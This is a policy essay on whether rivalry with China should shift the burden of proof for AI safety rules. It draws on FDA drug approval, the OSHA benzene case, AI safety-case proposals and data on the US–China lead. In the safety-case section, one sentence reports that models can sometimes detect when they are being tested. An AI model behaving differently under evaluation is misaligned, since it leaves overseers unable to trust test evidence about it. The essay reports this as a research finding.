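# Competitiveness arguments in legislation and the burden of proof for AI safety rules

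## What it means to bear the burden of proof for a safety rule

In a dispute over a safety rule, the side that bears the burden of proof must justify its position or lose. American law puts this burden on the company that wants to sell a medicine, but on the government when it wants to restrict a chemical in the workplace. For artificial intelligence (AI), people still disagree about who should bear it, and much of the argument concerns a rival country, usually China. Lawmakers and companies say that a rule would slow their own country's developers while the rival's carry on, and they often imply that anyone who wants a rule needs a very good case. Whether rivalry changes who must justify what depends on what the burden consists of, which is easier to see in the law on medicines and workplace chemicals than in the debate over AI.

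### Drugs and benzene

An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the company files full reports of its studies of whether the drug is safe and works. Officials must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe. They must also refuse it if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", or if officials have too little information to decide, so doubt counts against the company.

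Congress introduced drug approval in stages, after people had died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing a similar approval system for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), recounts the history. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. The company had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 statute then required firms to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962 Congress extended that to 180 days and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

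For workplace chemicals, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on the regulator. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets exposure limits for American workplaces, cut the limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses, but its effects at 10 parts per million were much less clear. In such cases, OSHA's policy was to presume that a cancer-causing substance has no safe level unless someone clearly proved one, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The petroleum industry challenged the new limit and won, first in the court of appeals and then, in 1980, in the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice John Paul Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". By OSHA's own figures, the new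 limit would have reduced exposure for 35,000 workers and required about $266 million in capital spending and around $200 million in first-year operating costs. Stevens held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk.

Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was at least more likely than not, but only two other justices joined that passage. A fourth, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA could not leave industry to prove a safe level. William Rehnquist voted to strike down the limit on a different ground, and the other four justices dissented. A law journal comment, *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing" and the outcome a major setback for the agency.

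Powell also wrote that if OSHA pursued risk-free workplaces whatever the cost, its rules would impair the ability of American industries to compete with foreign businesses. This was one of his reasons for concluding that the agency should have to show a reasonable relationship between a rule's costs and its benefits, in addition to a significant risk. This early competitiveness argument would have added to what the government must prove, but it did not prevail. A year later, in the cotton dust decision, the U.S. Supreme Court took up the cost-benefit question and upheld a workplace standard without requiring the comparison.

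### The parts of the burden

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into parts because different people can bear them. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to change the decision. The default is whether the activity goes ahead or waits if nobody meets that standard.

The benzene case shows how employers can bear the burden of production while OSHA bears the burden of proof. OSHA's rule made employers measure the benzene in their air and provide medical examinations where it exceeded half a part per million. Industry never disputed that OSHA could order monitoring in general. Stevens added that OSHA could keep requiring it even below whatever exposure limit the agency managed to justify, and could use the results to lower the limit later. Under that arrangement, employers gather the evidence and pay for it, but the agency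 still loses if the evidence is weak.

The standard can also change while everything else stays the same, as it did for drugs in 2026. The FDA had historically relied on two clinical trials to show that a drug works. Two of its top officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. By their calculation, a useless drug has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck. Its chance of passing two is that probability squared, or about 6 in 10,000. They argued that better biological knowledge now makes up for the lost protection, and that each trial avoided saves a company $30 million to $150 million. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials were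 worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft guidance, takes the same approach.

Prasad and Makary call one trial the new "default", meaning what the FDA usually requires. The legal default did not change, so a company that provides no evidence still cannot sell its drug.

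So far this section has discussed the legal burden, which a legislature writes into a statute or a court reads into one. The political burden is less formal and falls on whoever lawmakers, reporters and voters expect to explain themselves, for instance in a hearing. No judge enforces it, and a person who carries it badly loses votes or sympathy instead of a case. A company may have no legal duty to show that its product is safe, but its chief executive may still have to answer a committee's questions about safety. Similarly, an agency head with full legal authority to delay a product may have to keep defending the delay for as long as it lasts.

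When OSHA proposed its benzene limit in 1977, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible level. It did not ask whether the existing limit of 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. Companies therefore had to explain why they could not comply, while OSHA did not invite questions about why the limit should fall. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the law had always required OSHA to justify lowering it.

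### When evidence is scarce

When evidence is plentiful, it matters little who bears the burden of proof, because the answer is the same either way. The evidence on benzene was thin. One study had found seven excess leukemia deaths among about 600 workers over 25 years, but those workers had breathed much higher concentrations than 10 parts per million, the existing limit. OSHA acknowledged that it had no empirical evidence of deaths from exposure at 10 parts per million, but it also had no evidence that such exposure was harmless. An industry witness calculated that the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among some 30,000 workers, and OSHA declined to rely on the estimate. The allocation of the burden decided the case, because the same record led to a limit of 1 part per million under OSHA's presumption and left the limit at 10 under the Court's rule.

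How strong the evidence needs to be is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much harm a needless rule would do compared with a missed danger.

Legislatures often place the burden of proof on the party that holds the information. A drug maker knows its own compound and runs its own trials. Outsiders who try to reconstruct a company's facts can get them wrong. The interim study that prompted OSHA to act on benzene covered workers at two Ohio factories in the 1940s, and the report OSHA received misstated how much benzene they had breathed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They argue that developers have more information, expertise and resources than regulators, so it is more efficient to make developers work out what adequate safety practice is.

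That is a sound reason to put the burden of production on the company, but a weaker reason to put the burden of proof there too. A government can compel a company to hand over its data and still bear the burden of proof itself, losing if the data show little, which is how benzene monitoring worked. Companies also have an interest in presenting their information favorably. Buhl and colleagues concede that reviewers might pass inadequate submissions, and that regulators who rely on industry for their knowledge of safety practices may develop less expertise of their own.

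### Precaution and its opposite

There are two competing general views on how to handle the uncertain cases. The first is the precautionary principle. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe it in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, when an activity could cause significant harm and delay may have irreversible consequences, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking preventive measures. The best reason for this is that a society can later lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo an extinction, and proof of the danger may come too late for anyone to act on it. The three law professors argue that the principle is a general principle of international law and that it obliges states to regulate AI, though they acknowledge that its precise legal content is disputed. The size of the risk is also disputed. They cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers, over a third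 of whom thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows how worried the researchers were, but it does not measure the probability of a catastrophe.

In this form, the principle lowers the standard of proof. A government may act without certainty, but it still has to point to a plausible serious harm. Stronger versions also shift the burden, so that whoever wants to proceed must prove the activity is harmless. OSHA's cancer policy was a strong version. The Supreme Court rejected it as a reading of OSHA's statute, but Stevens noted that Congress may choose otherwise, as it had for pesticides when it deliberately made manufacturers establish the continued safety of their products.

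The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite view, "permissionless innovation", which holds that people should be free to try new things until someone shows harm. The best argument for it is that nobody can prove the absence of all risk. As Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in his benzene concurrence, "Perfect safety is a chimera." Requiring such proof would therefore stop useful things along with dangerous ones, and the people who would have gained from the useful things would never learn what they missed. Much of what anyone knows about a product's dangers also comes from its use, so a rule that forbids use until the evidence exists can prevent the evidence from ever existing.

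Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm would be visible early and whether anyone could reverse it. Freedom to proceed works well for a faulty gadget that its maker can recall. Leukemia takes years to appear, and the benzene opinion dealt with that partly by relying on medical tests to catch signs of illness in time. For the most capable AI models, one camp expects warnings and time for repairs, while the other expects that the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

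### The AI versions

The AI proposals date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Andrea Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, a paper that first appeared in October 2023 ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit, wanted governments to ban companies from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. For large models below that cap, a company would have to show evidence of safety before going ahead. Miotti was writing against responsible scaling policies, voluntary documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for. Under these policies, Miotti argued, a model is presumed safe until testers show that it is dangerous, which reverses the practice of high-risk industries. Miotti also objected that developers could set their own policies aside if they judged that a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. Companies had therefore written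 the competitiveness argument into their own rules before any legislature had adopted it.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers to make a positive case that their activities keep risk below a limit set by the regulator. The proposal is modeled partly on nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Its illustrative limits for AI include 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The evidence could come from a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and from the developer's own security and emergency planning.

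A safety case is the document in which a developer would make that argument. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has four components:

- an objective, for example that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million;
- arguments that the system meets the objective;
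- evidence for the arguments;
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which all this holds.

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and a regulator or the company's own leadership decides. All of them start by assuming that the system is unsafe. British regulators and others have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, although Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way and cite critics who say these cases give false assurance.

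A safety case also addresses part of Miotti's complaint. A developer with only a scaling policy can choose its own danger thresholds and report that its model stayed under them. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why those thresholds are the right ones.

The serious objection is that nobody knows how to write a convincing safety case for a highly capable model, as proponents themselves acknowledged in 2024. Buhl and colleagues thought a developer could defend the models of the time by showing that they were too weak to do catastrophic harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. They wrote that for more dangerous systems "we do not yet know how to reliably assure" safety. Wasil and colleagues reported that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that models could sometimes detect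 when they were being tested, which undermines evidence from their outputs. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among five major obstacles to an approval system.

If the company bears the burden and no accepted test exists, every application fails, and a rule that looks like drug approval works as a ban. Miotti would accept that for the most powerful systems. Opponents call it a moratorium under another name, and the comparison with drug approval does not fully resolve their objection, since a drug maker knows what a successful trial looks like. But the lack of an accepted test also hurts the government if it bears the burden. Stevens could tell OSHA that it need not wait for deaths because it had studies of workers exposed to benzene, and because its rulings on other carcinogens, some of which drew on animal experiments, showed ways to judge whether a risk is significant.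 A regulator trying to show that an unreleased model is more likely than not dangerous has much less evidence and precedent to draw on.

So the objection seems stronger against a demanding standard of proof than against placing any duty on developers. A government can ask for less than proof. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to submit safety cases but have no power to block a release. Developers would then bear a burden of production but could still release by default.

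Companies acted on this before legislatures did. According to Buhl and colleagues, by late 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks (company-wide policies for managing risk), and four had done so. European Union law already required developers to manage risks from their models. Druzin and colleagues reported in 2025 that in the United States, the Trump administration had revoked the main federal executive order and California's governor had vetoed the state's safety bill. When Miotti revised the paper in September 2025, a duty to show safety first was still only a recommendation to governments.

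### Five questions for any legal text

A statute usually has to be more specific about the burden of proof than a speech does. Five questions help identify where a legal text places the burden: what is the default, who must provide evidence, how strong must the evidence be, who judges it, and how long does the decision last? The answers for the two American cases follow.

| Question | New drugs | Benzene limit after 1980 |
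|---|---|---|
| Default | The company may not sell | Exposure up to the old limit of 10 parts per million continues |
| Who brings evidence | The company | OSHA, partly from data that employers must collect |
| How strong | Adequate safety tests; for effectiveness, at least one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence | Significant risk at least more likely than not |
| Who judges | The FDA, with appeal to the courts | OSHA first, then the courts on review |
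| How long it lasts | Until the FDA withdraws approval | Until OSHA makes better findings and issues a new limit |

"Substantial evidence," in the third row, means different things in the two bodies of law. In drug law it means well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. In the OSHA statute it means the support that a court looks for in the agency's record, and expert opinion about uncertain science can provide that support.

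A single statute can also place the burden of proof differently for different activities. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, but it may begin testing the drug on people 30 days after filing its information with the agency, unless the agency orders a halt. Officials who order a halt must give their reasons in writing, such as an unreasonable risk to the participants.

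## What counts as a competitiveness argument

In political science, framing an issue means stressing one consideration so that it weighs more than the others, even if the facts stay the same. A senator who wants faster drug approvals can talk about patients waiting for a cure, while an opponent can talk about the people who died in 1937 after taking a liquid sulfanilamide medicine. Competitiveness framing presents a policy choice mainly as a matter of keeping up with or beating a rival country or economy.

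People also mention rivals without arguing for anything. For *Mainframes*, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 news articles for descriptions of AI as a race. They distinguished writers who used the race to explain the state of the world, writers who criticized the idea, and writers who used it to call for change. Only the last group offers the rival as a reason for or against a rule, so only that use matters for the burden of proof.

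### Three claims about a rival

Lawmakers and companies often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that a rule reduces domestic firms' market share, that it leads firms to move abroad, and that it lets a rival state gain military or political power.

Whether a rule makes firms lose market share depends largely on who has to obey it. Every company that sells a new drug in the United States needs FDA approval, so the requirement gives foreign sellers no advantage there. The benzene limit bound only American workplaces, so a foreign producer could ship its goods without bearing the cost, which worried Justice Powell in 1980. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon, made a similar complaint in 2021 about a House antitrust bill that would have restricted mergers by American companies but not by their foreign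 rivals.

A claim that firms will leave depends on whether a business can move and whether moving would help it. A chemical plant that relocates overseas escapes OSHA's rules, but a drug maker that relocates still needs the FDA's permission to sell to Americans. An AI developer could move to escape a rule on training models in a particular place, but it could escape a rule on offering them to customers there only by giving up those customers. If a firm does leave but moves to Canada, that does little to help China.

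The claim about state power is the most serious and takes the most steps to prove. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A company can lose sales without its country losing any power, so evidence of lost sales does not prove this claim.

In practice speakers shift from one of these arguments to another. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and said that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The notes thus treated one firm's market position as a national interest. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly predicted that the country with the biggest AI industry would write the world's standards and gain commercially and militarily.

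### Arguments that need no rival, and arguments about survival

A competitiveness argument, unlike a plain argument for innovation, would fail if the rival did not exist. Adam Thierer makes both kinds of argument in R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). In his case for permissionless innovation, he objects to treating AI developers as "guilty until proven innocent of hypothetical future harms". He mentions Europe as an example of what heavy regulation does to investment, and his objection would stand even if Europe were not a competitor. He also argues that differing state laws would make it harder for American firms to compete with China, which is a competitiveness argument because it depends on China being a rival.

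*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), CSET's follow-up study, similarly separates the competition frame from an "Economic Gold Rush" frame, in which AI makes the world richer. Writers who use the gold-rush frame tend to talk about absolute gains rather than who gains more than whom.

Securitization is a stronger move than either. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars in Copenhagen developed the idea in the 1990s. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that a powerful actor declares that something threatens the survival of a nation, an economy or something else with a claim to survive, and uses the threat to justify measures outside the normal rules. The declaration alone is only a "securitizing move", which succeeds if the relevant audience accepts it.

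Scholars have struggled to say what acceptance by an audience looks like. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, discusses a proposal to treat policy change as the sign of acceptance, and the problem that policies change by degrees. The audience may also be divided. In 2003 Tony Blair did not persuade the British public that the country should invade Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament. This resembles the split between political and legal burdens of proof, since a government can get legal authority without convincing voters.

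Most people who make competitiveness arguments, such as a trade association warning of lost sales, want lawmakers to weigh economic losses against a rule's benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a 2024 essay, writing that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in the contest over AI. If lawmakers accept that, the ordinary costs and benefits of a testing rule hardly matter. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result "Regulation Sacrifice" and accuses officials and AI firms of using national-security rhetoric strategically to bring it about.

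But people who want strict AI rules make securitizing moves too. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) counts warnings of existential risk from AI among them. A proposal to ban large training runs because they could end humanity appeals to survival just as Aschenbrenner does, with AI as the threat instead of China. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that people who use a technology in their jobs will resist abstract talk of threats, while claims about distant, hypothetical systems will meet little resistance because nobody has experience that could contradict them. If that is right, both camps will meet less resistance when the subject is future AI.

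### Titles and operative text

The competitiveness framing can appear in a bill's title, findings (the opening statements of fact) or purpose clause, in the name of a hearing, or in the choice of witnesses. None of these creates legal duties, which are in the operative text, the sections that require, forbid or authorize something. American courts may still consult findings and purpose clauses when a provision is ambiguous.

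President Trump's January 2025 order on AI has a policy statement about sustaining "America's global AI dominance". That phrase doesn't address any of the five questions about the burden of proof, such as what the default is, who must bring evidence and what standard applies. Whether the order moved the burden depends on its instructions to agencies.

A title can suggest the opposite of a bill's effect on large companies. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill from 2021, would have restrained the biggest technology platforms, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association attacked it as a danger to national security. Also in 2021, President Biden used competition with foreign companies to argue against tolerating domestic monopolies, writing in an executive order that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

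Guo and Zhang's study offers broader evidence that governments can use the same words for different rules. They mapped which terms appeared within 15 words of each other in official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. All three governments wrote about safety and risk, but their best-connected terms differed. The European ones concerned product certification, such as "conformity assessment". The American ones were areas of use, such as education, employment and finance, and the Chinese ones concerned generated content and its labeling. The method shows which terms officials use together, but it cannot show who bears the burden of proof. The American texts included Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had revoked by the time the study appeared.

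Hearing titles and witness lists are better evidence of what a committee's leaders want than of what the law will be, because the chair normally picks the title and most of the witnesses. Senate hearings on AI went from "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in May 2023 to "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, and in January 2026 a House committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party".

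### How Washington came to talk about a race

The idea was in use before it became popular. Senator Ted Cruz warned of ceding AI leadership to China and Russia at a hearing in 2016, and the CSET researchers found that the share of AI articles using the competition frame in their three outlets had peaked in 2015. The turning point in Washington came in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history in Transformer, describes how American defense and technology circles immediately took up the plan. Within a year, Zuckerberg was telling the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

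American news sources rarely framed AI as a competition between 2012 and 2020. Imbrie and colleagues found the competition frame 1,702 times in 125,567 articles mentioning AI, or in little more than 1 percent of them, though it was still the most common of the four frames they tracked. More than a fifth of those uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, and the count includes rivalry between companies as well as countries.

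The idea took a more official form in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if it did not act. Congress had created the body, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission recommended more research money, a larger Pentagon AI budget and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Some of its officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches humans at most cognitive work, would gain a lasting advantage.

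Trump's advisers still described AI as a race but changed the strategy. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which favors selling American chips and software widely. The race framing had supported restricting exports under the previous president, and now it supported loosening those restrictions.

Both parties like the race argument largely because it supplies a goal and leaves the means open. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) collects examples. Republicans cited the race to support lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power for data centers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it to attack the administration for letting China buy certain AI chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America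 who does not support the White House's framing, told Transformer, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some lawmakers doubt that the argument still works so well. In January 2026 the Republican representative Blake Moore said he worried that the phrase had become commonplace and that Congress kept repeating it without a strategy.

### Company influence

Companies have promoted the framing heavily when rules threatened them. In 2024 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the state's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and linked every request to China, including its request for looser copyright rules for training data. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical policy brief, describes an earlier case in which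 twelve former national security officials signed a 2021 letter warning that antitrust bills would help China. Politico later reported that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to technology companies.

CSET researchers found that the Americans who most often cited the race to call for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Stone, in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, companies, academics and others in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers used race language very consistently, while advocates and academics used many different frames.

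These findings show who makes the argument and who stands to gain from it. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the argument false. Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has called for tighter chip export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called such controls misguided. Critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organizations that the article credits with shaping Biden's China policy.

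The closest study of competitiveness arguments in Congress is Leach (2026), *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Using thematic analysis, Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into recurring ideas. The three that stood out were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that advances the country's values and interests, a belief Leach calls "AI nationalism".

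Some of the quotations are clear appeals to rivalry. William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance security and misuse concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach concludes that such talk shuts down criticism of the technology.

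The study shows how the language sounds in a hearing room, but it is weak evidence of how common or effective that language was. Leach is openly critical from the first footnote, which quotes the linguist Emily Bender calling AI "a marketing term", and set out to find industry-dominated ideas of the public interest. The paper has no counts of how often each idea came up. It also has no comparison group, such as hearings with few industry witnesses or hearings on another technology, so it is hard to know whether the witnesses changed what senators said. The text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, although 21 people testified. Leach's appendix labels eight of the 21 as "tech industry" alone and lists five more with a mixed or former connection to the industry.

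The nationalism category is also wider than competitiveness framing. It includes Sam Altman's plea not to hinder small companies and an IBM executive's call for "precision regulation", neither of which mentions a rival. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation, which he said harms the public. He was treating China as a bad model, and his warning would make sense even if China were far behind.

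Thierer, who favors light regulation, remembers senators and witnesses at the first of these hearings proposing new agencies, licensing and audits. Leach, by contrast, describes senators in the same series of hearings who would not consider slowing the technology down. Both descriptions can be accurate, since licensing need not slow development. Senators could evidently talk about Chinese values and about licensing AI companies on the same day.

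### Whether there is a race

Critics say the description is wrong as well as convenient. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, so the two are not independent sources. The critics' best evidence is Chinese policy. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concerns spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the further criticism that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

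Defenders describe a broader contest. Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* calls the competition the defining technological rivalry of a generation. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, argues that countries which adopt American AI will also absorb American approaches to privacy and government, whereas China uses data to monitor its citizens and suppress dissent. His argument would hold even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. The critics' evidence therefore weakens the claim that one country is about to win a decisive advantage much more than the claim that the two countries compete for markets, influence and military strength.

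Others accept that the rivalry is real but doubt that it settles policy. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* calls the arms race a handy rhetorical device but rejects it as a guide for policy. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real", but that politicians use it to justify measures, such as overriding state laws, that should be judged on their own merits.

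Calling AI development a race may also help create one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that if American officials insist on a race, China may feel compelled to run one. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

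## The argument from rivalry to a reversed burden, premise by premise

Someone can accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI and still ask why that should change who has to justify a safety rule. Speakers at hearings rarely spell out the steps. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety rules slow the development of AI.
2. A lead over the rival is valuable, and it lasts.
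3. The rival will not restrain itself.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the rules prevent.
5. So those who want a rule must prove its need first.

The premises concern facts and values, while the conclusion concerns procedure. All four premises could be true and the conclusion might still not follow.

### Thierer's case

Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, gave Congress an unusually full version of this argument in testimony to three House subcommittees in 2025. In April, Thierer (2025) began by admitting that China had caught up with startling speed. Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that American developers were firmly in the lead. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost. Alibaba, Tencent and a startup called Manus followed with strong systems within about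 two months.

Thierer argued that much more than sales was at stake. AI strengthens both an economy and a military, and it carries its makers' values. Chinese developers, for example, must build the Communist Party's censorship into their models, so if China supplied the world's AI, its methods of control would spread too. He thought that trade restrictions could not contain Chinese AI and that China would not honor a treaty, so America could only try to stay ahead. He concluded that America must not let "fear-based policies" get in the way, "or else China wins".

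More than 1,000 AI bills had appeared in under five months, most of them from state legislators, and in May Thierer warned that a founder working from a dorm room might face hundreds of different definitions, compliance duties and liability threats. He credited the light rules that Congress adopted for the internet in the 1990s with creating a digital sector that produced more than $4 trillion of gross output in 2022. He argued that consumers would be protected without new AI rules because laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. In September Thierer (2025) contrasted America's "try-first" philosophy with Europe's "regulate-first" model.

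Thierer argued for a reversed burden of proof before he used the rivalry to support it. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that people who think an AI product is risky "need to prove it" with a cost-benefit analysis. He relied mainly on the value of learning by trial and error, and China played no part in the argument. The rivalry therefore adds weight to a view he would hold anyway. Anyone who rejects his general case for permissionless innovation would have to rely on the four premises alone to reach the same conclusion.

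In the same essay, Thierer made an exception for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He accepted the strictest precautionary controls for these harms and put autonomous weapons in that group. Many rules for frontier models are meant to prevent catastrophes, so a supporter of such rules could accept Thierer's test and argue only that frontier models meet it.

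### Delay

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. He also disputes the belief that safety rules cause enough delay to matter. After Congress reformed American drug review from 1992 onward, the median review fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while the number of approvals rose. Firms that tried out new products under supervision in the British financial regulator's "sandbox" were authorized 40 percent faster than others.

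Both examples show that a well-run procedure is faster than a badly run one, but not that a rule is faster than no rule, which is the comparison that matters to a developer who currently needs nobody's permission. A 9.9-month review would also be longer than the average American lead in AI, which is about seven months. Abiri concedes that clumsy rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

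Thierer's main evidence that regulation does harm is Europe, which he told Congress had "decimated" its digital sector with too many rules. Abiri relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes most of Europe's lag to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. A comparison of two continents that differ in all these ways cannot show how much the rules contributed to Europe's lag.

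The most direct evidence about AI comes from China. Since 2023 its regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while officials assessed it. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once regulators had standardized the paperwork. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

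This supports the first premise for one kind of rule, the approval system, which can delay the first applicants by half a year and later ones by much less. A duty to publish a safety plan or report accidents takes staff time but does not delay a release. Anyone who argues that "regulation" will lose the race therefore has to name the rule and estimate the delay it would cause.

### The length of a lead

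Abiri's strongest numbers are about how quickly leads shrink. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

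The gap has not closed since then. By March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model by 39 Arena points, or 2.7 percent. Such percentages are hard to interpret because Arena's chess-style scale has an arbitrary zero. A 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

Other measures changed quickly in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report on figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking at a much lower price. In October, *China narrowing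 AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

The American lead looks steadier when measured in months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring of 2026. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months, but CAISI had fixed its tests in advance and included some that were not public. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025.

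Abiri is therefore right that any one lead fades within months, but American companies have kept replacing each lost lead with a new one. If regulators reviewed every finished model for three months while its developer worked on the next, each release would come three months late, and an average lead of seven months would shrink to four. That loss would matter, but it would not keep growing, and the United States would usually still be ahead.

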